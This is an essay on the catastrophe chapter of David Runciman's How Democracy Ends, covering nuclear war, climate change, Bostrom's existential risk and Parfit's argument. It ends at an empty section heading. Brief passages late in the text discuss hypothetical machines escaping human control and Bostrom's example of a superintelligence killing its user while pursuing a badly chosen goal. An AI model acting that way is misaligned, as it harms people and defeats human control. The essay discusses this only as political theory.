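# David Runciman's How Democracy Ends on catastrophe and existential risk

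## The book and the question its second chapter asks

In *How Democracy Ends* (2018), the British political theorist David Runciman considers how a long-established democracy, above all the United States, might fail. The second of its four chapters deals with catastrophes such as nuclear war, calamitous climate change, bioterrorism and killer robots. Runciman asks what these dangers do to democratic politics and whether democratic politics can do anything about them.

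When *How Democracy Ends* came out, Runciman was Professor of Politics at Cambridge and head of its politics department. He resigned in April 2024 to work full-time on his history of ideas podcast, *Past Present Future*. In a 2013 talk at the Carnegie Council, *The Confidence Trap*, he called himself primarily a historian of ideas, and he argues as one, from past episodes and analogies. The editors of *Boston Review*, introducing Joshua Cohen's interview with him, describe *How Democracy Ends* as more an exercise in political imagination than a study in comparative politics.

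Donald Trump's election prompted Runciman (2018) to write *How Democracy Ends*. In the book, he recalls watching the inauguration of 20 January 2017 in a Cambridge lecture hall with students who stopped laughing soon after Trump began to speak. Yet he told Andy Fitch, in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, that his first thought after the election was that this is not how democracy ends. He expected American institutions to survive Trump, but it troubled him that nobody seemed able to say what those institutions could not survive, because people who try to picture a failed democracy still imagine the tanks and dictators of the last century.

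The chapters are "Coup!", "Catastrophe!", "Technological takeover!" and "Something better?". Runciman begins with the armed seizure of power, which he thinks unlikely in rich countries, and the quieter ways elected leaders can subvert a constitution. After the chapter on catastrophe, he turns to technology companies and to machines that make decisions people are too busy to make. He then considers alternatives to democracy, including modern authoritarianism and epistocracy (rule by those judged to know most), and ends with an imagined presidential inauguration on 20 January 2053.

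### What Runciman means by democracy

Runciman starts from a minimal definition of democracy, in which the losers of an election accept that they have lost and hand over power without violence. His shorthand is that "the people with guns don't use them", by which he means the politicians who command the armed forces, and their generals. By his count, the losers of American presidential elections had accepted the result fifty-seven times. They failed to do so once, in 1861, when Southern states went to war rather than live under Abraham Lincoln. Runciman argues that a republic can cope with a defeated challenger who won't concede, but that a sitting president who refuses to leave could destroy it. He wrote this before the 2020 election, when Trump, by then the incumbent, refused to accept defeat but did leave office.

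A country can pass this test for decades while its elections matter less and less, so Runciman also explains what democracy is for. He told Cohen that it promises people dignity, which they get from having a voice, and results, meaning that somebody solves their problems. For much of the twentieth century, elections provided both, because they gave citizens a voice and were also how societies dealt with wars and slumps. He fears that the two are now separating, as problem-solving shifts to specialists and machines and what citizens say becomes noise.

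Cohen pressed him on this, pointing out that the America of 2053 still counts as a democracy under the economist Joseph Schumpeter's definition, which requires little more than competition for office. Somebody wins an election and takes power. Runciman replied that even Schumpeter assumed a change of office changes something. In the 2053 story it changes very little. There are pop-star candidates and a new style of campaigning, but nobody has dealt with the climate or with technology's effects on work.

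The exchange gives a definite meaning to Runciman's claim that democracy "could fail while remaining intact", but he sets no threshold for how little difference an election must make before democracy has failed. He admitted as much to the Los Angeles Times, in *A century of surviving crises left democracy overconfident and vulnerable*, saying that people living in a democracy have no way of judging how much trouble they are in.

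Two reviewers think the definition is too narrow. Sean Kippin, writing for the London School of Economics, complains that Runciman confines democracy to elected representatives, courts, a free press and a set of rights, and so passes over trade unions and the other institutions that once gave working people some power over economic life. John Gray (2018), in *How democracy dies*, objects that Runciman dismisses the "illiberal democracy" of Viktor Orbán's Hungary as a parody, although a tradition going back to Rousseau treats democracy without liberalism as a real form of government. Kippin's complaint has some bearing on catastrophe because, if people need practice in acting together before they can face a common danger, unions are one of the places where they used to get it.

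### The midlife crisis

Runciman compares Western democracy to a miserable middle-aged man who buys a motorbike on impulse, with Trump as the motorbike. The ride may end in a fireball, but more often the bike ends up parked in the street and the man stays miserable. Runciman means the analogy to change where people look for trouble. Political scientists have mostly studied young democracies, which collapse when the soldiers or the rich stop trusting the system. An old democracy has nearly the opposite problem, because its citizens trust its institutions so habitually that they may not notice when those institutions have stopped working. Democracy, he told Cohen, "thins, and it hollows—it doesn't snap". In this process, which Runciman calls hollowing out, elections, parliaments, courts and newspapers carry on but decide less and less.

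Runciman expects this because of wealth and age. Colin Kidd's review in the London Review of Books repeats the book's claim that no democracy has gone back to military rule once its output rose above $8,000 per head. On this view, the worst that rich countries should expect is to resemble Japan since its boom ended or Greece after its debt crisis, elderly societies with bitter politics but no final breakdown. A listener at one of Runciman's talks, who had not read the book, doubted this in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *How Democracy Ends*, on the grounds that all states collapse eventually and that the calm rich democracies have enjoyed since 1945 is a short and favourable period to generalise from.

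Runciman writes in the preface that the demise of democracy will be drawn out "unless the end of the world comes first". He says the present crisis differs from earlier ones in three ways: political violence has declined, information technology has gone through a revolution, and the threat of catastrophe, which used to stir people into action, now stupefies them.

### The Confidence Trap

The suspicion that success is dangerous comes from Runciman's earlier book, *The Confidence Trap* (2013). The Royal Society of Arts' notice for his lecture of the same title (RSA, 2013) summarizes the thesis that modern democracies are remarkably good at recovering from crises but remarkably bad at avoiding them. Runciman follows them through seven bad years, which Plattner's *Flirting with Disaster* (2014) lists as 1918, 1933, 1947, 1962, 1974, 1989 and 2008.

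Runciman's guide is Alexis de Tocqueville, the French aristocrat who toured the United States in the 1830s and concluded that democracies make more mistakes than other governments but also correct more of them. Runciman's account of 1918, which he gave to the Carnegie Council, shows the pattern. For the first half of the year, Western capitals were in a panic, and commentators on the democratic side half admired the iron will of the German command. Then the war turned in the democracies' favor. They had made more mistakes than their enemy, but unlike the German generals, they could drop a failing policy. After winning, they moved on to other things with the same restlessness and missed the chance of a lasting peace.

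Runciman builds the trap from such episodes. An elected government lets a problem grow because nothing yet forces it to act. When the problem becomes a crisis, the government improvises and the country narrowly gets through. Everyone then has more reason to believe that the country will get through next time, and so less reason to act early. Plattner quotes him comparing this to a game of chicken, which is harmless until it is lethal. In an interview with Prospect, *Crisis, what crisis?*, Runciman used the economists' term moral hazard for the way people who feel immune to the consequences of their mistakes make bigger ones. Voters feel immune too. He told The Economist, in *The death of democracy and birth of an unknown beast*, that many supporters of Brexit and Trump may have had too much faith in democracy, enough to believe it could survive anything they did to it.

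Seven cases cannot prove that complacency accumulates in this way. Runciman picked the years himself and, as Plattner notes, concedes that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. He also limits the argument to countries where democracy had already taken root, so a collapse in a younger democracy does not count against it. But his later chapter on catastrophe depends only on the more modest part of the theory, that muddling through takes time. A government can correct a mistake only if it still exists when the mistake comes to light. In 2013 Runciman already said that climate change might break the pattern, because its effects take so long to appear that people could recognize the danger fifteen years too late. Other dangers leave too little time to respond, as in the worst moments of the 2008 financial crisis, when politicians had only hours to act.

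In *How Democracy Ends*, Runciman writes that stable democracies can "stave off the worst that can happen without tackling the problems" behind it, a sentence the London Review of Books quotes. Kidd finds this grimly reassuring, and for a debt crisis it is. It is much less reassuring for a danger that nobody can survive even once. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that such a danger has a one in a hundred chance of occurring each year, and that governments get through every scare without ever reducing that chance. The chance of getting through seventy years is then 0.99 to the power of 70, or slightly less than even, though every year of survival would look like evidence that the system works.

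### Two questions about catastrophe

Researchers call dangers of this kind existential risks, meaning risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently destroy its potential. A plague engineered to leave no survivors would qualify. The Black Death may have killed a third of the people of Europe, but it does not qualify because Europe recovered. Permanence matters as much as deaths do. A world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count as existential even if it killed no one, but one that lasted ten years would not, however horrific it was, because people could recover from it.

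Runciman's "catastrophe" is a wider term that covers any disaster large enough to destroy a society's way of life, whether or not anyone survives. He also uses "existential" loosely. In the interview with Cohen, he applied it to the world wars of the twentieth century, which threatened the survival of nations but not of the species. According to one reader's notes, *[Review and notes] How Democracy Ends*, the chapter considers three ways in which modern civilisation could destroy itself: weapons of mass destruction, ruin of the environment and totalitarianism. Runciman illustrates them with three famous pieces from the *New Yorker*.

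Runciman deals quickly with the question of whether a catastrophe could end democracy. Of course it could, he says in the preface, but that would be the least of anyone's worries, since the survivors would be "too busy scrabbling for survival to care much about voting". Kippin reports the same answer from the chapter itself, with a comparison to *The Road*, Cormac McCarthy's novel about a father and son crossing a burnt-out America.

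This is hard to dispute for a true collapse, but it is not very informative. Where a society survives a disaster, history has examples of democracy both failing and taking hold. The crisis of 1933 ended the Weimar Republic. Yet Germany and Japan suffered about as complete a disaster as a country can in the Second World War and came out of it as stable democracies, as Rita Hauser reminded Runciman when she questioned him at the Carnegie Council. The forum post's writer worries about shocks well short of collapse, because people in rich countries are softer than their ancestors and less danger would now be enough to disrupt a country. That is a guess, but an answer about scrabbling survivors does not cover the possibility.

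Whether democracy can *prevent* a catastrophe is a separate question, about the years before anything has happened. Runciman approaches it through paralysis, asking in the preface how great the risk is that, faced with such threats, "the life drains out of democracy anyway" while people fail to decide. The reader's notes record a conclusion from the chapter that "democracy cannot control existential risk", and the thought that civilisation may end before democracy does.

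Reviewers tend to treat this question as part of the question of whether democracy would survive. Kippin moves in consecutive sentences from the jaded inaction that nuclear threats now produce to the priorities of survivors, then describes the whole discussion as being about what might end democracy. Gray lists catastrophe as one of three ways in which democracy can end. The book's title invites that reading, but the two questions can have different answers. A country might hold a fair election one week and perish in a nuclear war the next, in which case its democracy met the minimal definition to the last but failed at the problem that mattered most. Or a government might avert the danger by handing it to experts whom no voter can remove, leaving everyone with a thinner democracy. Runciman sees a pull toward the second outcome. He told Cohen that saving people from nuclear war or from hostile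 machines is an enormously technical business, and that it encourages the idea that problem-solving belongs to "detached bodies that hover above democracy".

Runciman's case about prevention therefore rests on the claim that dangers such as nuclear war and environmental collapse paralyse people, which is not obviously true. He holds that the wars of the last century united democracies by giving their citizens a shared danger. Nuclear war and environmental collapse would also be shared dangers, and the reviewer in the Cato Institute's *How Democracy Ends* review finds it unclear why they should not unite people too.

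## Why nuclear war and climate change no longer mobilise citizens

John Hersey's *Hiroshima*, the earliest of the three *New Yorker* pieces Runciman uses to illustrate these dangers, filled the whole issue of 31 August 1946, a year after the bombing. Its 30,000 words follow six survivors, among them a clerk, a doctor and a widow with three children. According to The Millions' *An Invitation to Hesitate* (2016), the issue sold out almost at once and the book version sold more than three million copies. Americans already knew the bomb was powerful, but Hersey told them what it did to people. The BBC's *How John Hersey's Hiroshima revealed the horror of the bomb* quotes the editors' explanation that "few of us have yet comprehended" the weapon's destructive power.

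Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) described what DDT and other synthetic pesticides were doing to birds, fish and possibly people across the American countryside. Hannah Arendt's *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963) reported the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Arendt thought he had stopped thinking about what he was doing, and she called this the banality of evil. She made visible the danger of totalitarianism, and in particular how ordinary the people who run it can be.

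Runciman described all three works to Cohen as exercises in consciousness-raising. This fits his view, recorded in *[Review and notes] How Democracy Ends*, that these dangers owe more to inattention than to attention. If so, a writer who gets millions of people to pay attention has solved only part of the problem. The arms race continued after Hersey, and Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) did not start until 1958. Arendt provoked a long argument about guilt and obedience but no particular reform. Only Carson's book clearly led to a change in policy. The three works are therefore thin evidence that raising consciousness used to solve problems, and Runciman's evidence from war is better.

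### What a galvanising threat does

Runciman's interviews suggest that mobilisation begins when citizens feel that a danger threatens all of them and know who could reduce it, usually their own government. They then press that government with votes, strikes and marches, and it acts because it needs their support. Having a voice and solving problems become parts of one activity, and people who have seen this work are readier to try it again.

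Runciman told The Economist that wars of national survival meant "we were all in it together", whereas the crises of this century leave people feeling that "we are all in it separately". In the world wars, people fought, made shells, paid new taxes and lived on rations, and their governments could hardly ignore them afterwards. According to the economist Pierre Lemieux's review in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, Runciman argues in the book that social reform and the First World War together tamed the populism of the Progressive Era. War also reduced inequality by destroying wealth. Western countries now fight with professional soldiers and drones, and most of their citizens only watch. Runciman thinks this removes the main experience that used to connect politics with survival.

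Lemieux questions, in brackets, why nuclear war or environmental ruin would not also supply a "collective experience", but he does not develop the point. Runciman's most promising reply would be that sharing a danger is different from sharing a task. A nuclear exchange might kill everyone in a city, but preventing one gives most residents nothing to do from day to day.

This reply works less well for climate change, which gives nearly everybody something to do. Runciman (2019), in *Democracy Is the Planet's Biggest Enemy*, expects survival to require less meat, smaller homes and fewer cars. That sounds much like wartime rationing. If people once accepted ration books and now resist a fuel tax, something else about the danger must explain the difference.

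### Pesticides and carbon

Runciman told Cohen that climate change differs from pesticides in its time-frames and in being global. When a town sprayed its elms, residents could find dead robins on their lawns the next spring, but carbon dioxide is invisible and the warming it causes builds up over decades. Nathan Gardels, the editor of *Noema* magazine, quotes the book's description of environmental apocalypse as "only ever a creeping catastrophe", which people experience "as a rumor". Gardels concludes that the future has no constituency among today's voters.

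Pesticides also did much of their damage near where people used them, so the residents who suffered could complain to officials with some power over the spraying. According to the reader's notes on the chapter, climate change is too diffuse and uneven for people to feel its effects clearly. Many of those who will suffer most live in other countries or are not yet born, so they cannot vote where the emissions come from.

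A national government could restrict the sale of a pesticide made by a few companies, but it cannot stop the world from burning coal, oil and gas. Even a country's own emissions record is hard to judge, because it can cut domestic emissions while importing steel and cement from places that still emit. Gardels cites an estimate by Ali Hasanbeigi and Daniel Moran that making traded goods produces more than a quarter of global greenhouse gas emissions.

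After *Silent Spring*, President Kennedy's science advisers examined pesticides and in 1963 largely supported Carson. Richard Nixon's administration set up the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and two years later the agency banned most uses of DDT. Even this success took ten years and needed a broad environmental movement as well as a book. But farmers could switch to other pesticides, and the ban left the rest of the economy largely unchanged. Climate policy, by contrast, has to replace the energy supply and survive several changes of government while doing so.

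Andy Fitch raised the good objection that a book about pesticides galvanised people in the early 1960s, even though it might have seemed far too local for a public already preoccupied with nuclear war. Runciman conceded that he had reached no conclusion about why some ways of framing a problem catch on. He pointed out that nobody had expected a difficult book by the economist Thomas Piketty to become so influential. He could still point to two obstacles, the structure of climate change and the noise of modern media, in which more people can speak but each is harder to hear.

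That answer is honest, but it weakens his argument. If Runciman cannot explain why Carson succeeded, he cannot be confident that nobody will rouse the public about the climate as she did about DDT. The differences in time, place and responsibility explain why carbon is harder to control than DDT, but they do not show that people cannot be roused about it.

### Apocalypse fatigue

Hersey and Carson told readers things they did not know, but nearly everyone today has already heard the warnings about climate change. Runciman calls the resulting weariness "apocalypse fatigue". Mark Beeson notes in his review for the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Reading Room* that Runciman locates this fatigue in the affluent West, where a problem that might be expected to include everybody has instead divided people. In the passages that the London Review of Books quotes, Runciman also puts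 biodiversity loss and nuclear proliferation among the "creeping" threats that people know about but that lack political "bite".

Runciman writes of the two sides in the climate argument, "Both sides care and neither side cares". He refuses to divide them into people who want to save the planet and people who don't. Both care because nobody wants the world to end. Neither cares because voters in a democracy mind far more about "who gets to tell them what to do". Voters seldom face the end of the world in daily life, but they do face taxes, regulations and lectures from politicians, so the argument shifts from the danger to who is giving the orders.

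The French yellow vest protests fit this description rather well. President Macron wanted to raise green taxes on fuel, and The Nation's *Democracy's Midlife Crisis* (2019) reports that protesters complained he talked about the end of the world while they worried about the end of the month. But their complaint was also about money. People who think a tax is unfair to them may not be tired of hearing about apocalypse or especially bothered about who is in charge, and they might accept a policy that shared the cost differently.

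The polling in Runciman's 2019 essay also casts doubt on the claim that neither side cares. Nearly half of British voters aged 18 to 24 called global warming the most pressing issue, against fewer than 20 percent of those over 65. In the United States, 10 percent of eligible voters under 30 thought climate change "not very serious", against 40 percent of those over 65. Runciman thinks that people become more averse to loss as they acquire more to lose, and that someone who has never owned a car will find it easier to do without one. He does not blame selfishness, since older British voters rank education almost as highly as the young do. The old are also more numerous and more likely to vote, so on this evidence many young people are outnumbered rather than weary.

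### The nuclear counter-example

Cohen was puzzled by the claim that technical dangers to the whole species paralyse democracies, because nuclear weapons have always posed such a danger. A professional class of strategists, the subject of Fred Kaplan's book *The Wizards of Armageddon*, had always dominated nuclear policy. Yet the 1980s produced very large disarmament movements, and Cohen thought it easy to argue that they changed what governments did.

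The British movement grew quickly once NATO governments agreed to take new American missiles. By April 1980, over 40 percent of people in an opinion poll thought a nuclear war likely within ten years. Kate Hudson, a former general secretary of CND, gives its national membership as 4,267 in 1979, 90,000 in 1984 and over 100,000 in 1985, with a further 250,000 people in local groups. The reader's notes on Runciman's chapter give CND two million members at its peak, which is far too high even with the local groups added, and may be a slip in the notes. Hudson puts the crowd at CND's biggest demonstration, in Hyde Park on 22 October 1983, at 400,000, while the LSE puts it at about 300,000.

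The movement did not win its immediate demand. Labour fought the June 1983 general election on a policy of unilateral disarmament and lost badly. The missiles began to arrive in November. But four years later Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which abolished the whole class of weapons, and by 1991 the cruise missiles had left the British base at Greenham Common. Hudson calls this a triumph for popular protest.

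Historians disagree about how much credit protest deserves. Wittner writes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that the US campaign to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons won over most of the public and entered the Democratic platform. According to a Wilson Center account of Wittner's argument, public opposition led Reagan's advisers to see the president's pro-nuclear rhetoric as a liability, scrap plans to deploy the neutron bomb in Europe and favour a "zero option", under which both superpowers would give up their intermediate-range missiles. Wittner also credits earlier protest with helping bring about the testing moratorium of 1958 and the Partial Test Ban Treaty. His critics reply that the freeze campaign had lost much of its force before Reagan's re-election in 1984, well before the INF Treaty of 1987. Some of the officials who backed the zero option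 had also expected Moscow to refuse it.

Even a cautious reading supports Cohen. Protest made the existing policy harder to defend and disarmament more attractive to propose, although Gorbachev's arrival probably mattered at least as much. The British case is awkward for Runciman for another reason, because voters could not stop the missiles through an election. Voice and problem-solving were therefore already partly separate in the years he treats as democracy's best.

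Runciman called the age of the nuclear state "the big counter-example and the big puzzle", since democracy had its glory days between 1947 and 1989, under the threat of Armageddon. He replied that Cold War disarmament was a particular kind of challenge. Two superpowers pointed their weapons at each other, and campaigners knew that they had to direct their efforts at the leaders of those states. He said that the threat is now "massively dispersed" and that people find it harder to imagine where to begin.

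The dispersal of nuclear weapons among more states explains part of the decline in protest, but not all of it. India, Pakistan and North Korea have built arsenals since the early 1980s. Jacobin's *Thermonuclear Slop and the Return of the Bomb* (2026) describes how President Macron announced plans to expand France's arsenal in March 2026, during the American and Israeli assault on Iran. A protester in London or Chicago has little influence over most of these governments. But the United States and Russia still own the great majority of the world's warheads. When Trump took the United States out of the intermediate-range treaty in 2019, campaigners had a named leader and a specific decision to oppose, yet no crowd on the scale of Hyde Park appeared.

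Secrecy and speed cannot explain why nuclear war no longer mobilises citizens either. *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* argues that very few people can start a nuclear war, that nobody could reverse the decision in time, and that most of those affected would live outside the country that makes it. These are strong reasons to doubt that nuclear weapons can ever be under democratic control, but they also applied in 1983, when people still marched.

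A simpler possibility is that people stopped marching because they thought the danger had passed. The Independent dates CND's decline to the start of disarmament talks between the superpowers in the mid-1980s. That would be a demobilisation through relief, and citizens who feel relieved are not frozen by fear, even if the relief is mistaken. William Perry, a former American defense secretary, warned in 2016 that the risk of a nuclear catastrophe was greater than during the Cold War and that most people were "blissfully unaware" of it, a remark quoted in The Nation's *The Escalating Nuclear Threat Finally Has the Public’s Attention. Now What?*

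Runciman uses the Korean crisis of 2017 to test what happens when people do become aware of the danger. North Korea tested missiles that could reach the United States, and Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". Some people thought war was imminent, but according to Gray, Runciman argues that the crisis had little or no effect on the democratic status quo. The environmentalist Jonathon Porritt, a CND supporter since the 1970s, made a similar observation in *Imagining a Non-Nuclear World*, saying he could not understand why people, especially the young, were not terrified.

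Citizens had certainly noticed the nuclear threat. *Nuclear Weapons Pose the Ultimate Threat to Mankind*, in The Nation, reports that Google searches for "World War III" reached a record in April 2017 and that disarmament movements were reviving. That October, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons won the Nobel Peace Prize, having pressed for a United Nations treaty banning the weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty. Hardly any of the public's fear, or of the organised action that some took, reached the governments with the weapons. Runciman may also have judged too soon, since CND needed about five years to reach its peak, whereas Trump and Kim Jong-un were shaking hands in Singapore by June 2018.

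### Movements that nobody predicted

Cohen's other objection was that every movement comes as a surprise. Hardly anybody in the early 1950s foresaw the campaigns for civil rights and women's liberation, though both look inevitable in retrospect. Somebody in 2023 or 2053 might likewise report that a movement had given democracy a new capacity to solve existential problems. He said the only question was how high the hurdle is.

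Runciman thought this fair but saw a harder problem than Cohen did, because he sees unfamiliar dangers and weakening institutions at the same time. Dangers like those of the last century might galvanise even weakened institutions, and robust institutions might cope with unfamiliar dangers. He adds that the decline feeds itself, since people who stop believing that democracy can deal with the biggest problems find it hard to recover that belief.

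This is a reason to expect fewer successful movements, but it does not address the point about surprise. Runciman's own examples strengthen that point. He told Fitch he was struck that Margaret Thatcher, Pope John Paul II, Deng Xiaoping and Ayatollah Khomeini all seemed to come from nowhere before they changed the politics of 1979. Five years earlier, he said, nobody could have predicted their impact.

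Within a year of the book's publication, a new mass movement on the climate emerged. In April 2019 Extinction Rebellion, a British protest group that borrowed tactics from the civil rights movement, brought parts of London to a halt. The Swedish activist Greta Thunberg, then 16, told politicians at Westminster that they had betrayed her generation, and leading figures from both main parties promised to do better. Not all the protesters were young, and police arrested an 83-year-old man who had climbed onto the roof of a train.

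Runciman responded by changing his position. In the 2019 essay he accepts that long-running street protests can sometimes push politicians to act when elections do not, and he recommends putting more energy into civil disobedience and citizens' assemblies than into elections and party-building. That June, Britain wrote a target of net zero emissions by 2050 into law. Its official climate advisers had recommended the target, so the protesters were not solely responsible, but they had helped make it difficult to refuse. Runciman still thinks electoral politics is badly suited to agreeing on what to do about the climate. This claim is easier to defend than the one in his preface, "We freeze in the face of our fears", because it blames parties and elections rather than citizens.

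## Bioterror, intelligent machines and the Cambridge researchers

Nuclear weapons and climate change have already left evidence, from the survivors Hersey interviewed in Hiroshima to flooded streets. Catastrophes caused by engineered plagues or intelligent machines are still hypothetical, and the worst of them would leave no survivors. On these dangers, Runciman draws on the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 paper brought the term "existential risk" into academic use.

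### Acting before the demonstration

People have learned to cope with most dangers by living through them. As Bostrom points out in *Existential Risks*, epidemics, wars, poisonous foods and industrial accidents have happened many times, and societies have adjusted their habits and institutions after each one. Nobody is left to adjust after a disaster that kills everyone, so a government has to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it while it is still hypothetical.

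Bostrom wrote that democracies would struggle to "act decisively before there has been any visible demonstration" of what was at stake, and that waiting for one was not an option "because it might itself be the end". Runciman quotes this passage, according to the reader's notes on his chapter. The quotation in the notes starts at the word "democracies" and omits the condition that opens Bostrom's sentence, "without some degree of public support". Bostrom was describing an obstacle that persuasion might remove, and elsewhere in the paper he calls for more public awareness so that people can debate countermeasures.

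The passage also comes from an argument for pre-emptive force. Bostrom imagines a laboratory that has learned to build machines atom by atom. Other laboratories will soon learn to do the same, and somebody will eventually use the technique to make tiny robots that destroy the biosphere. Most countries agree to strict controls, but a few refuse. Bostrom thinks the countries that agreed must be ready to attack the ones that refused if persuasion and pressure fail, and he wants the public to accept this in advance.

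The Bush administration used similar reasoning about Iraq that same year, when Condoleezza Rice said nobody wanted the smoking gun to be a mushroom cloud. Iraq turned out to have no active nuclear weapons programme. A rule against waiting for proof makes it harder to stop officials who are mistaken, so the public's reluctance to act early also has some value.

A danger can also be demonstrated without killing people. Bostrom himself describes how Australian researchers, trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice, accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed every animal it infected. It did not affect humans, but it showed what an altered smallpox virus might do. After fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, governments took the search for dangerous asteroids more seriously. Dangers that give no such partial warning are the hardest for a democracy to deal with, and it is difficult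 to know in advance which these are.

### A century of risk in five-year terms

Even a steady, well-understood danger would rarely become apparent between elections. The British government's Stern Review of the economics of climate change (2006) assumed a 0.1 percent chance of human extinction each year when weighting future benefits. Bostrom (2012) notes in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that this amounts to 9.5 percent over a century, since the chance of surviving all hundred years is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 0.905.

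Over a five-year term, the chance of survival is 0.999 to the power of 5, or about 0.995. About 199 in every 200 governments would therefore finish their terms without the disaster, whether they had worked hard to prevent it or ignored it. Voters would re-elect or dismiss almost all of them for other reasons.

Suppose one government spends heavily and halves the annual risk. The danger during its own term falls from 0.5 percent to 0.25 percent, a change nobody could notice. If every later government kept the risk at the new level, the danger over a century would fall from 9.5 percent to about 4.9 percent. This would be an enormous achievement, but voters could not see it at any election. Nor could they punish a government whose neglect proved fatal, because it would never face another election.

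The Stern figure is an assumption, and other estimates are higher. Bostrom cites an informal poll, mainly of academic experts on catastrophic risks, in which the median estimate was a 19 percent chance of extinction by the end of the century. He warns that the respondents may not represent wider expert opinion. Spread evenly over a hundred years, even 19 percent comes to only about 1 percent per five-year term.

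Voters cannot judge prevention by its results. This is a stronger reason for Runciman's pessimism than apocalypse fatigue, because it would apply even to a fully alert public. But voters can still judge what a government does, as they do when they support an army in peacetime or strict building rules in a city that has not had an earthquake for generations.

### What each danger asks of citizens

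Preventing bioterrorism, which Runciman lists in his preface, requires citizens to accept controls on research that might also cure them. Bostrom worried about a virus that spread unnoticed long before it killed, and he pointed out that the mousepox team had published its work openly. Preventing misuse could therefore mean inspecting laboratories and keeping some results secret, so the public would have to trust officials who could not explain everything they knew. Disease monitoring, stockpiles of medicine and rehearsed quarantines are easier to justify to voters because they also help against ordinary epidemics, which voters remember.

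In the preface, Runciman also names "the rise of the killer robots", alongside nuclear war and calamitous climate change, as something that could finish off democratic politics. In arms control, the phrase means weapons that choose and attack targets without a human decision. Runciman seems to mean machines that escape human control, because he writes that intelligent robots are "still some way off". Campaigners against autonomous weapons can ask citizens to support a treaty, as earlier campaigners did with landmines. It is harder to campaign against a machine that might escape control in future, since people would have to accept limits on a useful technology before it had harmed them.

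Another problem with self-replicating machines is that they sound silly. Fitch told Runciman that he had heard people laugh at the mention of self-replicating nanotech robots. Bostrom took them very seriously in 2002. He thought that robots the size of bacteria, feeding on organic matter, would be easier to build than any defence against them, and that a ban would be hard to enforce because making them would need no rare isotopes or large factories. Citizens would have to support intrusive inspections, possibly in other countries, and they might be less willing to do so if they found the threat funny.

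Superintelligence, meaning a machine far cleverer than any person, raises what researchers call the alignment problem of how to make a machine pursue the goals its makers intend. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A badly chosen goal and enough power are sufficient for this to happen, even without malice. Runciman told Cohen that a democratic public finds it much harder to think about intelligent machines than about an economic depression. A depression puts people out of work, and they know roughly what they want the government to do about it.

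Yet Bostrom also wanted superintelligence to arrive early, because he thought it could help people deal with other dangers, such as nanotechnology. Whether to accept one danger in the hope of reducing another is partly a technical question, but it also depends on how much risk people are willing to take, and engineers have no special authority to decide that.

### Parfit and the last one percent

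According to the reader's notes, Runciman refers to the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit as well as to Bostrom when he discusses the "rarefied atmosphere" of existential risk. In 1984 Parfit asked people to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would believe the opposite.

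With a world population of eight billion, the first war would leave 80 million people alive. The second would kill them too, adding only about 1 percent to the number of deaths. But 80 million people could rebuild civilisation, which is only a few thousand years old, and Parfit expected the Earth to remain habitable for at least another billion years. The second war would prevent that future, which makes up nearly all of human history.

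Bostrom estimates that if a billion people at a time could live on Earth for a billion years, there could be about 10 to the power of 16 future lives of normal length. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth, on average, 100 million lives. He offers the priority of reducing extinction risk only as a rule of thumb, but it still depends on counting people who do not exist and on a vision of the long-term future. *Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, discusses how the field's most widely read works largely share that vision.

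This helps explain why the atmosphere seems thin to outsiders. For someone alive today, the two wars are almost equally bad, since the first gives them a 99 percent chance of dying. Nearly everyone who would lose out if the remaining 1 percent died too is unborn and cannot vote.

Even without Parfit's argument, however, voters have a reason to prevent extinction. On the Stern Review's figure, a 0.1 percent annual chance of losing the eight billion people now alive is equivalent to an average of eight million deaths a year, more than six times the number who die on the world's roads. The gap between the researchers and the public may therefore owe more to how researchers present the danger than to what each group cares about.

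### From technical questions to expert control

These dangers are hard to learn about from experience, which adds to the pull towards detached expert bodies that Runciman described to Cohen. Together, these two points lead to the conclusion in the reader's notes that "democracy cannot control existential risk". Runciman was more cautious when he told Cohen that some problems "are going to break free from democratic control" and that people may have to accept some of this.

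The precedent is the atomic bomb. According to the notes, the chapter reports an argument that democracy ended when the bomb was created, because ordinary people no longer controlled the most powerful means of shaping the future. The first test, in July 1945, is an even better example than the later arsenals. Bostrom calls it the first existential risk that humans created, because some of the scientists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but at the time a small group of them did the calculations in secret, and the public and almost everyone in Congress were unaware of the possible danger. Harry Truman learned the details of the project only after becoming president that April.

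But the secrecy came from the war as much as from the physics. An elected president started the project, and his successor decided to use the bomb. In 1946 Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission. Experts had great influence, but politicians had given it to them and could change the terms. The mass campaigns of the 1980s showed that people without technical training could form a view about missiles.

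The physicists could estimate the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere, but they could not use physics to decide what chance was worth taking to win a war. The conclusion in the notes is most convincing if "control" means voters' ability to supervise such decisions closely or reverse them in time. Even without that control, an elected government might be able to reduce the danger.

Runciman does not want experts to rule either. He told Fitch that an epistocracy may leave a country with "the wrong experts providing perfectly plausible answers for the wrong questions", and that in practice it would slide into technocracy, with engineers in charge instead of the wise. The history of existential risk research somewhat supports this worry. When Bostrom ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, he put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, ahead of nuclear war, superintelligence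 and engineered viruses. He offered the ranking only as a basis for discussion. A powerful agency created in 2002 to act on that ranking might have spent its first decade on a danger that has since received much less attention than AI or pandemics.

### The Cambridge researchers

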